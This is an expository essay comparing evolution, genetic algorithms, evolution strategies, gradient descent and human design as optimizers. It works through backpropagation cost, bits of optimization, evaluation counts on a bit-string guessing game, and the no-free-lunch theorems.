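# Comparing evolution, gradient descent and deliberate design as optimizers

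## The optimizers and the terms needed to compare them

Optimization is the search through many candidates for ones that score well on some test. Natural selection searches among organisms, and the test is how many descendants they leave. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern artificial intelligence, searches among the possible numerical settings of a neural network. Engineers search among designs for things like bridges and engines, and evolutionary algorithms search on a computer by imitating mutation and selection. All of these processes produce things that look well made, so people compare them, usually by saying that one is some number of times faster or more efficient than another.

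One such ratio comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Hinton explained backpropagation, the procedure that works out how every connection in a neural network should change, by first describing "a dumb mutation algorithm". This algorithm slightly changes one connection strength, or weight, and runs the network on a set of examples. It keeps the change if the results improve, then goes on to the next weight. Backpropagation handles all the weights at once, so with a billion weights it is, Hinton said, "a billion times faster than the dumb algorithm". In a later conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave a ratio of a trillion for a network with a trillion connections.

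This can easily lead to the claim that gradient descent is a billion times more efficient than evolution, and others make similar claims. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, calls backpropagation "vastly more efficient" than natural selection at calculating the same update. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, makes a similar case for human designers, repeating a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what a billion years of evolution could not. But Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, finds that when mutations are small, the slowdown of a simple genetic algorithm is set roughly by the number of directions in which the objective curves appreciably, rather than by the number of parameters, which may be far larger. *Simple Evolutionary Optimization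 Can Rival Stochastic Gradient Descent In Neural Networks* also argues against the view that evolution must lose in high dimensions.

These claims contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because they are ratios of different quantities. "A billion times more efficient" has no definite meaning without a baseline, a resource to count, a class of problems and a measure.

Hinton's baseline, mutating one weight at a time, is easy to beat. The figure of a billion does not apply to Whitelam's algorithm, which changes many parameters in each mutation.

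Hinton's ratio measures effort by the number of times the network has to run. Counting a backpropagation pass as five runs would reduce the ratio from a billion to 200 million, which hardly matters. In other comparisons, the choice of measure matters a great deal. The discussion under Wentworth's *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* measures a swimming bacterium's effort by the distance it travels, and a bridge designer's by the number of designs tested, however small the change. With d things to adjust, Wentworth puts the useful share of effort at about 1/√d for the bacterium and about 1/d for a blind bridge designer, though the second figure is an intuition without a strong mathematical argument behind it. With a thousand things to adjust, those shares are about 1/32 and 1/1,000.

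Hinton's ratio applies where somebody can write down the whole calculation that leads from the weights to the score. Hinton told Ford that evolution has no such calculation. The path from genes to a finished organism runs through an environment that nobody can predict, so the effect of a change has to play out in the world. Backpropagation cannot be used on that problem, so its billionfold speed advantage does not apply there.

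The comparison also depends on what is measured. Hinton measures the time it takes to improve all the weights a little. Other possible measures are the quality of the final result and how unlikely that result would be by chance, which is the idea behind counting "bits of optimization". Comparing speed alone can mislead if the two searches reach different solutions. Gao (2021) warns in *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* that the two methods sometimes behave completely differently, and gives the example of a network with two identical submodules whose outputs feed a combining function. A mutation will usually change only one copy, so the two no longer match, whereas a gradient step gives both the same update if the combining function treats them alike.

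### Search spaces, objectives and gradients

The *search space* is the set of all candidates that a procedure could produce. For a neural network with a fixed layout, a candidate is one complete list of weights, and the length of the list is the *dimension*, d. For the evolution of animals, the candidates are genomes, which determine, among other things, how a brain learns. A contributor to the online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* therefore likens the evolution of minds to a search over hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer fixes before training starts. Anyone comparing evolution with a training run should check that both search over the same kind of candidate.

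The *objective*, or fitness function, gives each candidate a score, which the search tries to raise. Machine learning usually inverts the score and calls it a *loss*, which the search tries to lower. An *evaluation*, or query, is one measurement of the objective at one candidate. It may take a microsecond of computing or the lifetime of an animal.

Natural selection has an objective only in a loose sense. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, argues that nothing in the cheetah's evolution specified speed as a goal. Only differential advantage counted, and stealth or a different metabolism might have provided it instead. The objective also changes as the population changes. When some trees grow taller and capture more sunlight, their descendants raise the height of the whole forest, and a tree must then be taller still to stay ahead.

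A *local optimum* is a candidate that scores better than all its near neighbours, although a better candidate may exist farther away. Any search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at one.

The *gradient* is the list of d slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter alone increases. For example, if the loss is x² + 10y², then at x = 3, y = 1 the loss is 19 and the slopes are 6 and 20. Moving each parameter against its slope, by a hundredth of the slope, gives x = 2.94 and y = 0.8 and lowers the loss to about 15. A *first-order method* can use these slopes directly. A *zeroth-order method* has only scores, so estimating the slopes would require measuring the loss at the starting point, again after nudging x alone, and again after nudging y alone. That is three evaluations for two parameters, and a billion parameters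 would require a billion and one evaluations for a single step.

Most zeroth-order methods do not estimate every slope. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, alternates between swimming fairly straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and it swims straight more of the time when there is more attractant around it. It reaches food this way without anything like a list of slopes.

### Five procedures

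**Natural selection** acts on organisms that differ in their genes. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, while mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply new variants. Even helpful variants spread slowly and unreliably. Yudkowsky applies two standard formulas from population genetics to a mutation whose bearers have 3% more children (s = 0.03). Its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s, or 6%. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone, or 768 generations in a population of N = 100,000. A second mutation that helps only alongside the first has almost no advantage until the first is common, so complex adaptations tend to evolve one piece at a time.

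**A genetic algorithm** turns this into a program. In Toffoli's account, the user represents each candidate as a string (the genome), keeps a population of these strings, scores each one with a fitness function, and uses the scores to decide how many offspring it leaves. The offspring, altered by mutation and often by splicing two parents together, replace the old population, and the cycle repeats. Only the fitness function depends on what the strings stand for, so the rest of the program works the same way for any problem. Whitelam analyses a simpler version with a single parent and M mutated copies, where the best of the whole group becomes the next parent.

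The kind of **evolution strategy** that matters most for neural networks keeps one central list of parameters. It makes many copies, adds random noise to every parameter in each copy, and scores the copies. Then it moves the central parameters toward an average of the random perturbations, weighted by score. No copy survives, but even a mediocre copy's score contributes a little information about which way to move. Engineers at Uber distinguish natural evolution strategies, a family of this type, from older evolutionary methods because each generation tries to follow an explicit mathematical gradient. The method still uses only scores, so it is a zeroth-order method.

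**Gradient descent on a neural network** works on the network's *parameters*, which are the weights on its connections together with some added constants. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches an output. A training step runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, computes the gradient of the loss, and subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the parameters:

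new w = old w − η × gradient,

where w is the list of parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times, with a fresh batch each time (hence the name *stochastic* gradient descent).

**Deliberate design** is search guided by a model of why things work, which lets a designer reject most candidates without building them. Yudkowsky lists several things that human designers can do and natural selection cannot: shape one part in anticipation of another that does not exist yet, change several interdependent parts together, and learn from a single test case. Wentworth stresses splitting a large problem into small parts that interact only weakly. If one strut of a bridge fails under load, an engineer looks at that strut, whereas a blind search might alter hundreds of others first. A commenter replied that this too is entirely trial and error, since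 engineers arrive at their rivets and beam angles by trying things out. Wentworth answered that designers do use blind search, but inside the individual parts, where there are few dimensions, and that the model is useful for tracking how the parts affect each other. That seems right, and it means that real design projects usually combine modeling with blind search, so a fair comparison has to count the tests they ran as well as the thinking.

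Computer versions of evolution go back to the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin developed evolution strategies to improve physical shapes by experiment. Their earliest version kept the better of a parent and its mutated child. John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the United States and set out the general theory in a 1975 book. Backpropagation has no single inventor. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton credited a master's thesis in Finland in the early 1970s, Paul Werbos at Harvard, and the control theorists Bryson and Ho. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its power in 1986, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series.

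### Why a gradient costs only a few evaluations

*Reverse-mode differentiation* lets a computer find a billion slopes with little more computation than it takes to find one score. Backpropagation is this method applied to neural networks. A very small network shows how it works.

Suppose three weights, 3, 0.5 and 4, multiply an input of 2 in turn. The intermediate values are 6 and 3, and the output is 12. If the right answer is 10, the error is 2 and the squared loss is 4. This calculation is one evaluation, or *forward pass*.

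The *backward pass* starts from the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 4, twice the error. The last weight multiplied a value of 3, so its slope is 4 × 3 = 12. The slope with respect to that value of 3 is 4 × 4 = 16, because the last weight is 4. The same two multiplications apply one step earlier, where the middle weight has slope 16 × 6 = 96 and the value of 6 has slope 16 × 0.5 = 8. The first weight then has slope 8 × 2 = 16. This gives the slopes for all three weights, and each step reused a slope already computed instead of starting over.

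Each weight affects the loss through the steps after it. The backward pass saves work by calculating the effect of those later steps once and reusing the result for earlier weights. In this example, the forward pass takes five arithmetic operations and the backward pass takes six. For a chain of 1,000 weights, the two passes together take 3,002 operations, about three times the 1,002 needed for a single evaluation. Nudging the weights one by one would take 1,001 evaluations, or just over a million operations. That is about 334 times as many as the two passes take, and the ratio grows in proportion to d.

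Real networks branch, and one value may feed several later steps. The backward pass then adds up the slopes that arrive from each of them. The cost stays low because each forward operation has a matching backward operation of similar cost. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, give the exact version for polynomials, which Baur and Strassen proved in 1983. If S(f) is the smallest number of additions and multiplications that suffices to compute a polynomial f, and ∇f is its gradient, then

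S(∇f) ≤ 5 · S(f).

The number of variables does not appear in the bound. Similar results hold for programs with a richer set of basic operations. Blondel and Roulet call the ability to obtain gradients with so little computation the pillar on which modern machine learning relies. Much of the comparison between gradient descent and its rivals also depends on it, because a first-order method gets d numbers with roughly the computation a zeroth-order method needs to get a handful.

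The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass (the 6 and the 3 above), so memory use grows with the number of steps. Programmers can save memory by storing only a few of the values and recomputing the rest, which takes more time. For a chain of 1,024 steps, one scheme that Blondel and Roulet describe stores 10 values instead of 1,024 and computes 5,120 steps instead of 1,023. A comparison that counts only evaluations leaves out both the memory and the extra computation.

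This advantage also depends on having the program that computes the score, and on its steps having useful derivatives. If the score is only "passed" or "failed", the slopes are zero almost everywhere, so knowing them doesn't help.

The effect of this condition depends on the stage of training. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In both stages, the training data usually include the right answer, so the loss is a formula and backpropagation applies from end to end. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes an attempt and receives a reward, which Hinton describes as much less information than the right answer. The reward often comes from outside the network, such as from a finished game or a piece of software that runs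 or crashes, and the trainer cannot differentiate through those. Trainers usually use backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the probability of an attempt, and find out how good the attempt is by trying it and looking at the score.

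## Choosing a measure: bits gained and the cost of gaining them

An efficiency is a gain divided by a cost. For the gain, the most general unit available is the bit of optimization, which Yudkowsky (2008) defined in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To use it, rank all possible outcomes from best to worst and count how many are at least as good as the one achieved. Then

bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

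Reaching the second best of eight outcomes is worth log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, because two of the eight (that outcome and the best one) are at least as good.

When some outcomes are more likely than others, the calculation needs a *baseline*, the distribution of outcomes expected without an optimizer. If p is the chance that a draw from the baseline is at least as good as the actual result, the result counts as log₂(1/p) bits. A one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits, and each additional bit halves that chance.

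In a simple guessing game, a searcher tries to find a hidden string of 100 zeros and ones by proposing strings of the same length. Each proposal's score is the number of places where it matches the hidden string. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, describes this problem, known as OneMax, as the best-studied benchmark in the theory of randomized search. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) scores 100, so finding it is worth 100 bits. A string that scores 75 is worth 22 bits, because about one random string in 3.5 million does at least as well.

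### Objections to the measure

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Finding the hidden string is worth 100 bits compared with random guessing, but only 15 bits compared with someone who gets each digit right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in everyday judgments. A solution that seems obvious to a person earns little credit, however hard a chimpanzee would find it, because the person's own abilities serve as the baseline. A figure in bits therefore means nothing until its baseline is known. (The same goes for active information, a related measure that takes the same logarithm of a ratio between two chances of success.)

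The measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Going from 50 matches to 51 adds 0.23 bits, while going from 99 to 100 adds 6.7, though the score rises by one in both cases. The online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* opens with a version of this complaint, which is that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that this depends on the problem. If half of all solutions are already worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, another 100 bits can't add much. Both sides have a point. Bits give an outcome's position in the ranking, so anyone who cares about value also has to look at the score.

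The measure also leaves out effort. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if it has unlimited time. Another compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. The two problems can easily be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either. Both solutions then score the same number of bits, although subtraction is trivial and no one knows a fast general method for the logic problem. Yudkowsky replied to a similar point that effort is a separate question. That is reasonable, but it means that bits of optimization can only be the numerator of an efficiency ratio.

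A different problem arises when people use bits as evidence that an optimizer was at work. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Variants based on utilities and distributions

Some later proposals try to account for value. One replaces each outcome's probability with its share of the baseline's expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is, counted upward from the worst one. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0 through 7, the top two supply 13 of the total of 28, so the second best is worth log₂(28/13) = 1.1 bits, instead of the 2 bits it gets from probability alone. This measure is hard to trust because adding an outcome that never happens can change it. If a ninth outcome has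 a utility of −1,000 and zero probability, utilities are counted from that new worst outcome, and the second-best outcome is worth 2.0 bits.

Another proposal compares whole distributions, so it can measure improvements in the odds. The score is the size of the smallest change to the baseline that would give at least the optimizer's average utility. Size is measured by relative entropy, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the baseline and q is the changed distribution. If the baseline gives a good outcome half the time and the optimizer raises this to 90%, the change is 0.74 bits. Certain success gives an infinite score, so this version is useless for the guessing game. Exchanging p and q gives 0.53 bits for the 90% optimizer and the familiar 100 bits for finding the hidden string.

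Such repairs can achieve only so much. Suppose a measure must vary smoothly, not depend on the units of utility, be zero when average utility stays the same, rise when average utility rises, and average over uncertain outcomes. Any measure that meets all these conditions is just average utility in other units.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, to measure how far a system acts as if it had a goal. The measure can use a known utility function, but it doesn't measure how well a search did. Yudkowsky's measure is still the most practical for comparing searches, provided that the baseline and the actual score appear beside it.

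### Three quantities measured in bits

People easily confuse the improbability of a result with the information a searcher receives from its evaluations or the information the finished product contains. In the guessing game, all three can be 100 bits. A searcher that has just worked out the string has a 1-in-2¹⁰⁰ result, has learned 100 unknown digits, and holds a string that takes 100 bits to write down.

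These figures can differ in other searches. If somebody submits 1,024 random strings and keeps the best, it will typically match in about 66 places, a gain of about 10 bits. The 1,024 scores are enough to work out the whole hidden string, because each score is a linear equation in the unknown digits and 100 independent equations determine all of them. Keeping only the best string discards most of this information. That string still takes 100 bits to write down, but most of those bits were set by chance.

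Conversely, if the hidden string happens to be 100 zeros and a program always proposes 100 zeros first, its result is worth 100 bits compared with random guessing, even though the program received no information beforehand and a few words are enough to describe the string. It is difficult even to estimate how much information a trained neural network contains.

### How much one evaluation can reveal

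Counting gives a ceiling on the information from one evaluation. If each evaluation has k possible answers, a searcher can be in k different situations after one evaluation, k² after two, and kᵗ after t. To identify one target among N, it needs at least N different situations, so

kᵗ ≥ N, or t ≥ log₂ N / log₂ k.

Each evaluation therefore supplies at most log₂ k bits. More precisely, according to Doerr, the average number of evaluations before the searcher proposes the target is at least ⌈logₖ N⌉ − 1. Random choices don't help, because a randomized searcher is a mixture of deterministic ones.

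A comparison has two possible answers, better or not, so it provides at most 1 bit (1.58 bits if "equal" is a third answer). A score in the guessing game has 101 possible values, so it provides at most 6.66 bits. Finding 100 hidden digits therefore takes about 100 comparisons or at least 15 scores.

Real searches usually gain fewer bits than the maximum because some answers are more likely than others. Most random strings match in 40 to 60 places, so the score of a random string supplies about 4.4 bits on average. A comparison whose answer is 99% predictable supplies 0.08 bits.

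The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a match in the first place earns 1 point, a match in the second earns 2, in the third 4, and so on. Every set of matches then gives a different total, so a single score reveals the whole string and the next proposal is certain to be right. A searcher that sees only how its proposals rank against each other needs more than 99 evaluations on this problem. For the original game, however, *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) shows that a ranking of all proposals so far is enough to find n hidden digits in a number of evaluations proportional to n/log n, the same growth rate as with full scores. A new proposal can supply more than one bit because it can land in many different places in a long ranking.

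Similar limits apply to continuous quantities. Halving the uncertainty about each of d parameters takes d bits, so it takes at least d comparisons. Doerr reports that Teytaud and Gelly proved very general lower bounds for evolution strategies that use only comparisons or rankings. These bounds seem to agree with the counting argument when applied to discrete problems.

Noise makes evaluations less useful still. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied bowl-shaped objectives with either noisy scores or comparisons that are only probably correct. In both cases, their algorithm's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T queries, and they showed that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many queries.

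If scores are exact real numbers, k is infinite and the counting argument gives no limit, but the search can still require many evaluations. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a nearly quadratic lower bound on the number of evaluations for convex objectives, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. The bound applies to any deterministic method, even one with exact scores and unlimited computation. The proof works by finding two objectives that agree at every point evaluated so far but have no good solutions in common.

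### Finding 100 hidden digits

The table compares six ways to play the guessing game. Each rate is 100 bits divided by the average number of evaluations, except where the table gives a bound.

| Method | Evaluations | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Standard one-parent evolutionary algorithm | 1,069 | 0.09 |
| Random single flips | 449 | 0.22 |
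| Flipping each digit in turn | at most 101 | about 1 |
| Best possible strategy | roughly 15 to 30 | roughly 3 to 7 |
| Gradient | one gradient, costing at most 5 evaluations | at least 20 |

**Random guessing** needs 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average, or about half as many if it never repeats a guess.

The **random single flips** method starts from a random string, flips one random digit at a time, and keeps the change if the score improves. While m digits are wrong, the chance of picking one of them is m/100, so fixing one takes 100/m evaluations on average, and fixing the last takes 100. About 50 digits are wrong at the start, so the total is 100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/1), or about 450. The more exact formula in Hwang and Witt (2019), *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, gives 449.

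**The standard one-parent evolutionary algorithm** flips every digit independently with a chance of 1 in n, and keeps the new string unless it is worse. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a very precise formula for its average cost, which Hwang and Witt give as

e n ln n − 1.8925 n + (e/2) ln n + 0.598.

For n = 100 this comes to 1,069. About 37% of the copies are identical to the parent, so evaluating them is wasted, and many others make correct digits wrong. Correcting the last wrong digit now takes about 270 evaluations. But the algorithm can change two or more digits at once, so it can escape from some places where flipping any one digit makes the score worse.

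**Flipping each digit in turn** takes one evaluation for the starting string and at most 100 more. Like random single flips, it uses only comparisons, but it never tests the same position twice. It is therefore more than four times as fast and reaches the maximum of about 1 bit per evaluation.

**The best possible strategy** uses the whole score. For large n, it needs between n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n evaluations, which suggests roughly 15 to 30 for n = 100. Erdős and Rényi showed in the 1960s that a searcher can come close to this by submitting random strings, recording their scores, and finding the hidden string that fits them all.

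A gradient reveals the whole hidden string at once. If the guessed digits can take any value between 0 and 1, the score has a slope of +1 wherever the hidden digit is 1 and −1 wherever it is 0. Under Baur and Strassen's bound, computing all 100 slopes takes at most five times as much computation as one evaluation. However, the searcher needs the scoring program to do this, and could read the hidden string directly from that program. In neural network training, the program contains the training examples but not the best weights, and each gradient only gives a direction for the next small step.

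Mutation can be faster than it is in the standard algorithm, but only up to a point. Doerr reports that a method that treats all positions alike and makes each new string from a single earlier one needs about 434 evaluations at n = 100, based on the leading terms of the formula. Flipping one random bit at a time is therefore already close to the best such method. Combining two strings can reduce the number of evaluations to a constant multiple of n.

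A search method can learn from failures. Suppose 99 of a string's 100 binary digits are correct, and the searcher makes many copies with 10 random digits flipped in each. A copy usually scores 89, but it scores 91 if the flipped digits include the wrong one. A method that keeps only improvements discards both kinds of copy, since both score below 99. But the searcher can tell from the score of 91 that the wrong digit is among those 10, and mixing that copy with the original string can then repair the error. Doerr describes a genetic algorithm that uses this idea to find the hidden string in a number of evaluations proportional to its length, n.

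Bits per evaluation can also vary within a single search. Random single flips take about 68 evaluations to get from 50 matches to 75, and gain 0.31 bits per evaluation. The remaining 25 matches take 382 evaluations and gain 0.20 bits per evaluation. A comparison of two methods' rates should therefore use the same target for both. The ranking in the table is also specific to this scoring rule. Hwang and colleagues mention objectives on which the one-parent evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of nⁿ evaluations, far more than the 2ⁿ needed to try every string.

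### Choosing what to divide by

The number of evaluations is only one way to measure how much work a search takes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked for both the number of trials and the number that have to happen one after another. These two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose a population method makes 100 copies of its current string, flips one random digit in each, and keeps the best copy if it is an improvement. It finds the hidden string in about 51 generations, using about 5,100 evaluations. Random single flips take 449 rounds, with one evaluation per round. If all the copies are evaluated at once, the population method is about nine times as fast, but it uses about 11 times as much energy if every evaluation uses the same amount.

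Bigger populations give diminishing returns. According to Doerr, the best methods that keep one parent and use only rankings need a number of generations proportional to n/log λ, where λ is the number of copies in each generation. Increasing λ from 10 to 1,000 cuts the generations to about a third but multiplies the evaluations by about 33.

Counting arithmetic can also reverse a ranking. To find the largest group of people who all know each other in a network of n people, a searcher can test every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 evaluations. It can then work out the answer without any more evaluations and submit it. For 100 people, that is 4,951 evaluations, including the submission. Working out the answer may take exponential time, which Doerr's measure does not count. The best strategy for the guessing game also uses fewer evaluations by computing more. A naive version would check all 2¹⁰⁰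 strings against the recorded scores, although faster methods exist.

Which unit to use depends on what is scarce. If an evaluation takes a microsecond, random single flips finish in less than half a millisecond, and a cleverer strategy that needs an hour of calculation is much slower. If an evaluation is a week-long laboratory test, and the tests have to run one at a time, random single flips take more than eight years. The cleverer strategy takes about 15 to 30 weeks, and the hour of calculation hardly matters.

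## Naming the problems: no-free-lunch theorems and when a ranking exists

The rates in the guessing game hold only for objectives that count matches with a hidden string. If we compared methods across every possible objective, all those that never repeat a guess would tie. Wolpert and Macready proved this for search in general in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

Their theorem concerns a finite search space X and a finite set of possible scores Y. Together they allow |Y|^|X| possible objectives. Two algorithms, a and b, make m evaluations each and never evaluate the same candidate twice. Then, for any sequence d of m scores,

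Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all possible objectives, and P(d | f, m, a) is the chance that algorithm a sees exactly the scores d, in that order, when it searches f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for both algorithms. Hill climbing, which moves to better neighbours, does no better on average than random search, or than a method that moves to worse neighbours on purpose.

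### Checking the theorem on three points

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1. This gives 2³ = 8 possible objectives. One algorithm always evaluates A, then B, then C. Another evaluates B first. If B scores 0, it evaluates A and then C, and if B scores 1, it evaluates C and then A.

| Scores of A, B, C | Seen in fixed order | Seen by the reacting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
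| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 011 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 010 |
| 101 | 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 101 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each of the eight sequences occurs exactly once for each algorithm. After two evaluations, each algorithm has found a 1 on six of the eight objectives. The reacting algorithm finds a 1 sooner on 010 and 011, and the fixed order finds one sooner on 100 and 101.

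The same thing happens in any finite space, because two different objectives never give an algorithm the same complete sequence of scores. The algorithm starts at the same candidate on both and makes the same choices as long as the scores agree. Eventually it reaches a candidate where the objectives differ, and the sequences differ there too. Since there are as many possible sequences as objectives, each sequence occurs exactly once. *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) bases its version of the theorem on this fact. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it ties as well.

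Past scores carry no information about future ones. If B scores 1, four objectives remain possible. A and C each score 1 in two of them, so there is no reason to prefer either. TU Berlin's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* describe the theorem as almost trivial and interpreting it as the hard part.

The rule against repeats matters because an algorithm that evaluates A, then A again, then B finds a 1 on six of the eight objectives, while one that evaluates three different candidates finds a 1 on seven. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit candidates break a condition the theorem needs. Many real methods revisit candidates, including the standard evolutionary algorithm, which does so whenever it copies a parent unchanged.

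The theorem also ignores computing time and covers only methods that work from scores. Gradient descent with backpropagation uses slopes as well, so the theorem does not show that it ties with evolution. Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for objectives that change during the search, as the height a tree needs does in a growing forest. Their result averages over a broad class of possible changes, so a changing objective does not by itself get around the theorem.

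### Which sets of problems have no ranking

People rarely care about every possible objective, but narrowing the set of objectives doesn't always produce a ranking of algorithms. A set of objectives is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any member's scores among the candidates always gives an objective in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that if every objective in a set is equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally over the set exactly when it is closed under permutation.

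The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, and any algorithm needs two evaluations on average to find the 1. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula, (N + 1)/(n + 1) for N candidates of which n are good enough, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Without 100, the set is no longer closed. An algorithm that tries C and then B needs 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that tries A, B and C in that order needs 2.5.

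Closed sets are rare. The eight objectives fall into four groups according to how many 1s they have, and a closed set must contain all or none of each group. So 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. For eight candidates instead of three, Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, put the fraction of sets that are closed at about 10⁻⁷⁴. These fractions are weaker evidence than they look, because they assume sets are picked at random, and nobody picks real problems that way. Igel and Toussaint ask what would follow if the closed sets were the important ones.

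Their answer relies on most search spaces having neighbours, such as strings that differ in one digit. A class can't be closed if the largest change in score between neighbours, across all its objectives, is smaller than the largest range of scores in the class. Shuffling the scores of the objective with that range could put its best and worst candidates side by side, which would break the limit. The guessing game easily meets this condition, since flipping one digit changes the score by 1 and the scores run from 0 to 100. Averaged over all possible shuffles of those scores, every non-repeating method would need about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations. A class also can't be closed if every objective in it has fewer local optima than shuffling could produce.

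Passing such a test guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer". Showing which algorithm performs better takes a further argument. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), for example, sets out a condition under which local search beats blind search.

Even recent work can make the theorem seem more fragile than it is. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) finds differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on small sets of binary functions, and treats them as a challenge to the theorem's universality. But such differences are expected on sets that are not closed under permutation, and could arise on a closed set only if another condition failed, such as equal weighting or the rule against repeats.

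All algorithms can still tie when objectives have unequal probabilities. Igel and Toussaint prove that they tie exactly when objectives that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. For example, no algorithm has an advantage if 000 has a probability of 0.1 and 001, 010 and 100 have 0.3 each.

### Continuous spaces

The tie between all algorithms rarely holds in continuous spaces. There is no uniform average over all objectives on an infinite space, so the continuous version of the problem assumes that the objective is drawn at random from some distribution. Auger and Teytaud showed that, typically, not all algorithms then have the same distribution of scores.

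Search algorithms can't all tie on continuous objectives unless those objectives are flat. One algorithm might start by evaluating the points 0.5 and 0.9, and another might start with 0.5 and 0.5001. If they tie on every measure, the gap between the two scores must have the same distribution for both. But the gap shrinks to zero as the points get closer together, so it must also be zero for 0.5 and 0.9.

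In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), Alabert, Caballero and colleagues found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof and reached a similar result with fewer assumptions. They also describe an exception, in which the score at every point on the line is independent of all the others. If those scores follow a bell curve, almost every such objective is unbounded in both directions, so it has no best point.

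Rowe and colleagues argue that this failure has more to do with probability theory than with search. Their version of the theorem doesn't use averages. Roughly, for any objective and any two algorithms, there is another objective on which the second algorithm gets the same scores that the first got on the original. This pairing still holds in infinite spaces, but it is little use to someone who expects smooth objectives, because the partner of a smooth objective may be extremely jagged. On a computer, which stores numbers with finite precision, the search space is finite again and the original theorem applies. The limit on steepness then serves the purpose that continuity served in infinite spaces.

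### Are real problems outside the theorem?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems escape the no-free-lunch theorems because they have patterns. They study supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. A related theorem for this setting shows that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% over all possible yes-or-no labellings. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a program much shorter than the data themselves. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), or about 1 in 500,000 for 20 bits.

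Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% in each of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a coding scheme can record the labels in about 152 bits instead of 1,000, plus the bits needed to describe the model. Goldblum and colleagues did this with trained neural networks. Even counting the size of the compressed network, they saved a great deal of space on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard collections of images. Networks designed for images were also biased toward the right labels on tables about subjects such as airline delays, so real problems in different fields seem to share some structure.

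A searcher needs patterns that connect candidates, so that one candidate's score helps to predict another's. Compressibility does not guarantee such patterns. Suppose one string of 100 binary digits scores 1 and all the others score 0. About 100 bits can describe this objective, although its full table of scores has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Yet the set of all such objectives is closed under permutation, so no non-repeating method is better than any other at finding the 1, on average across the set.

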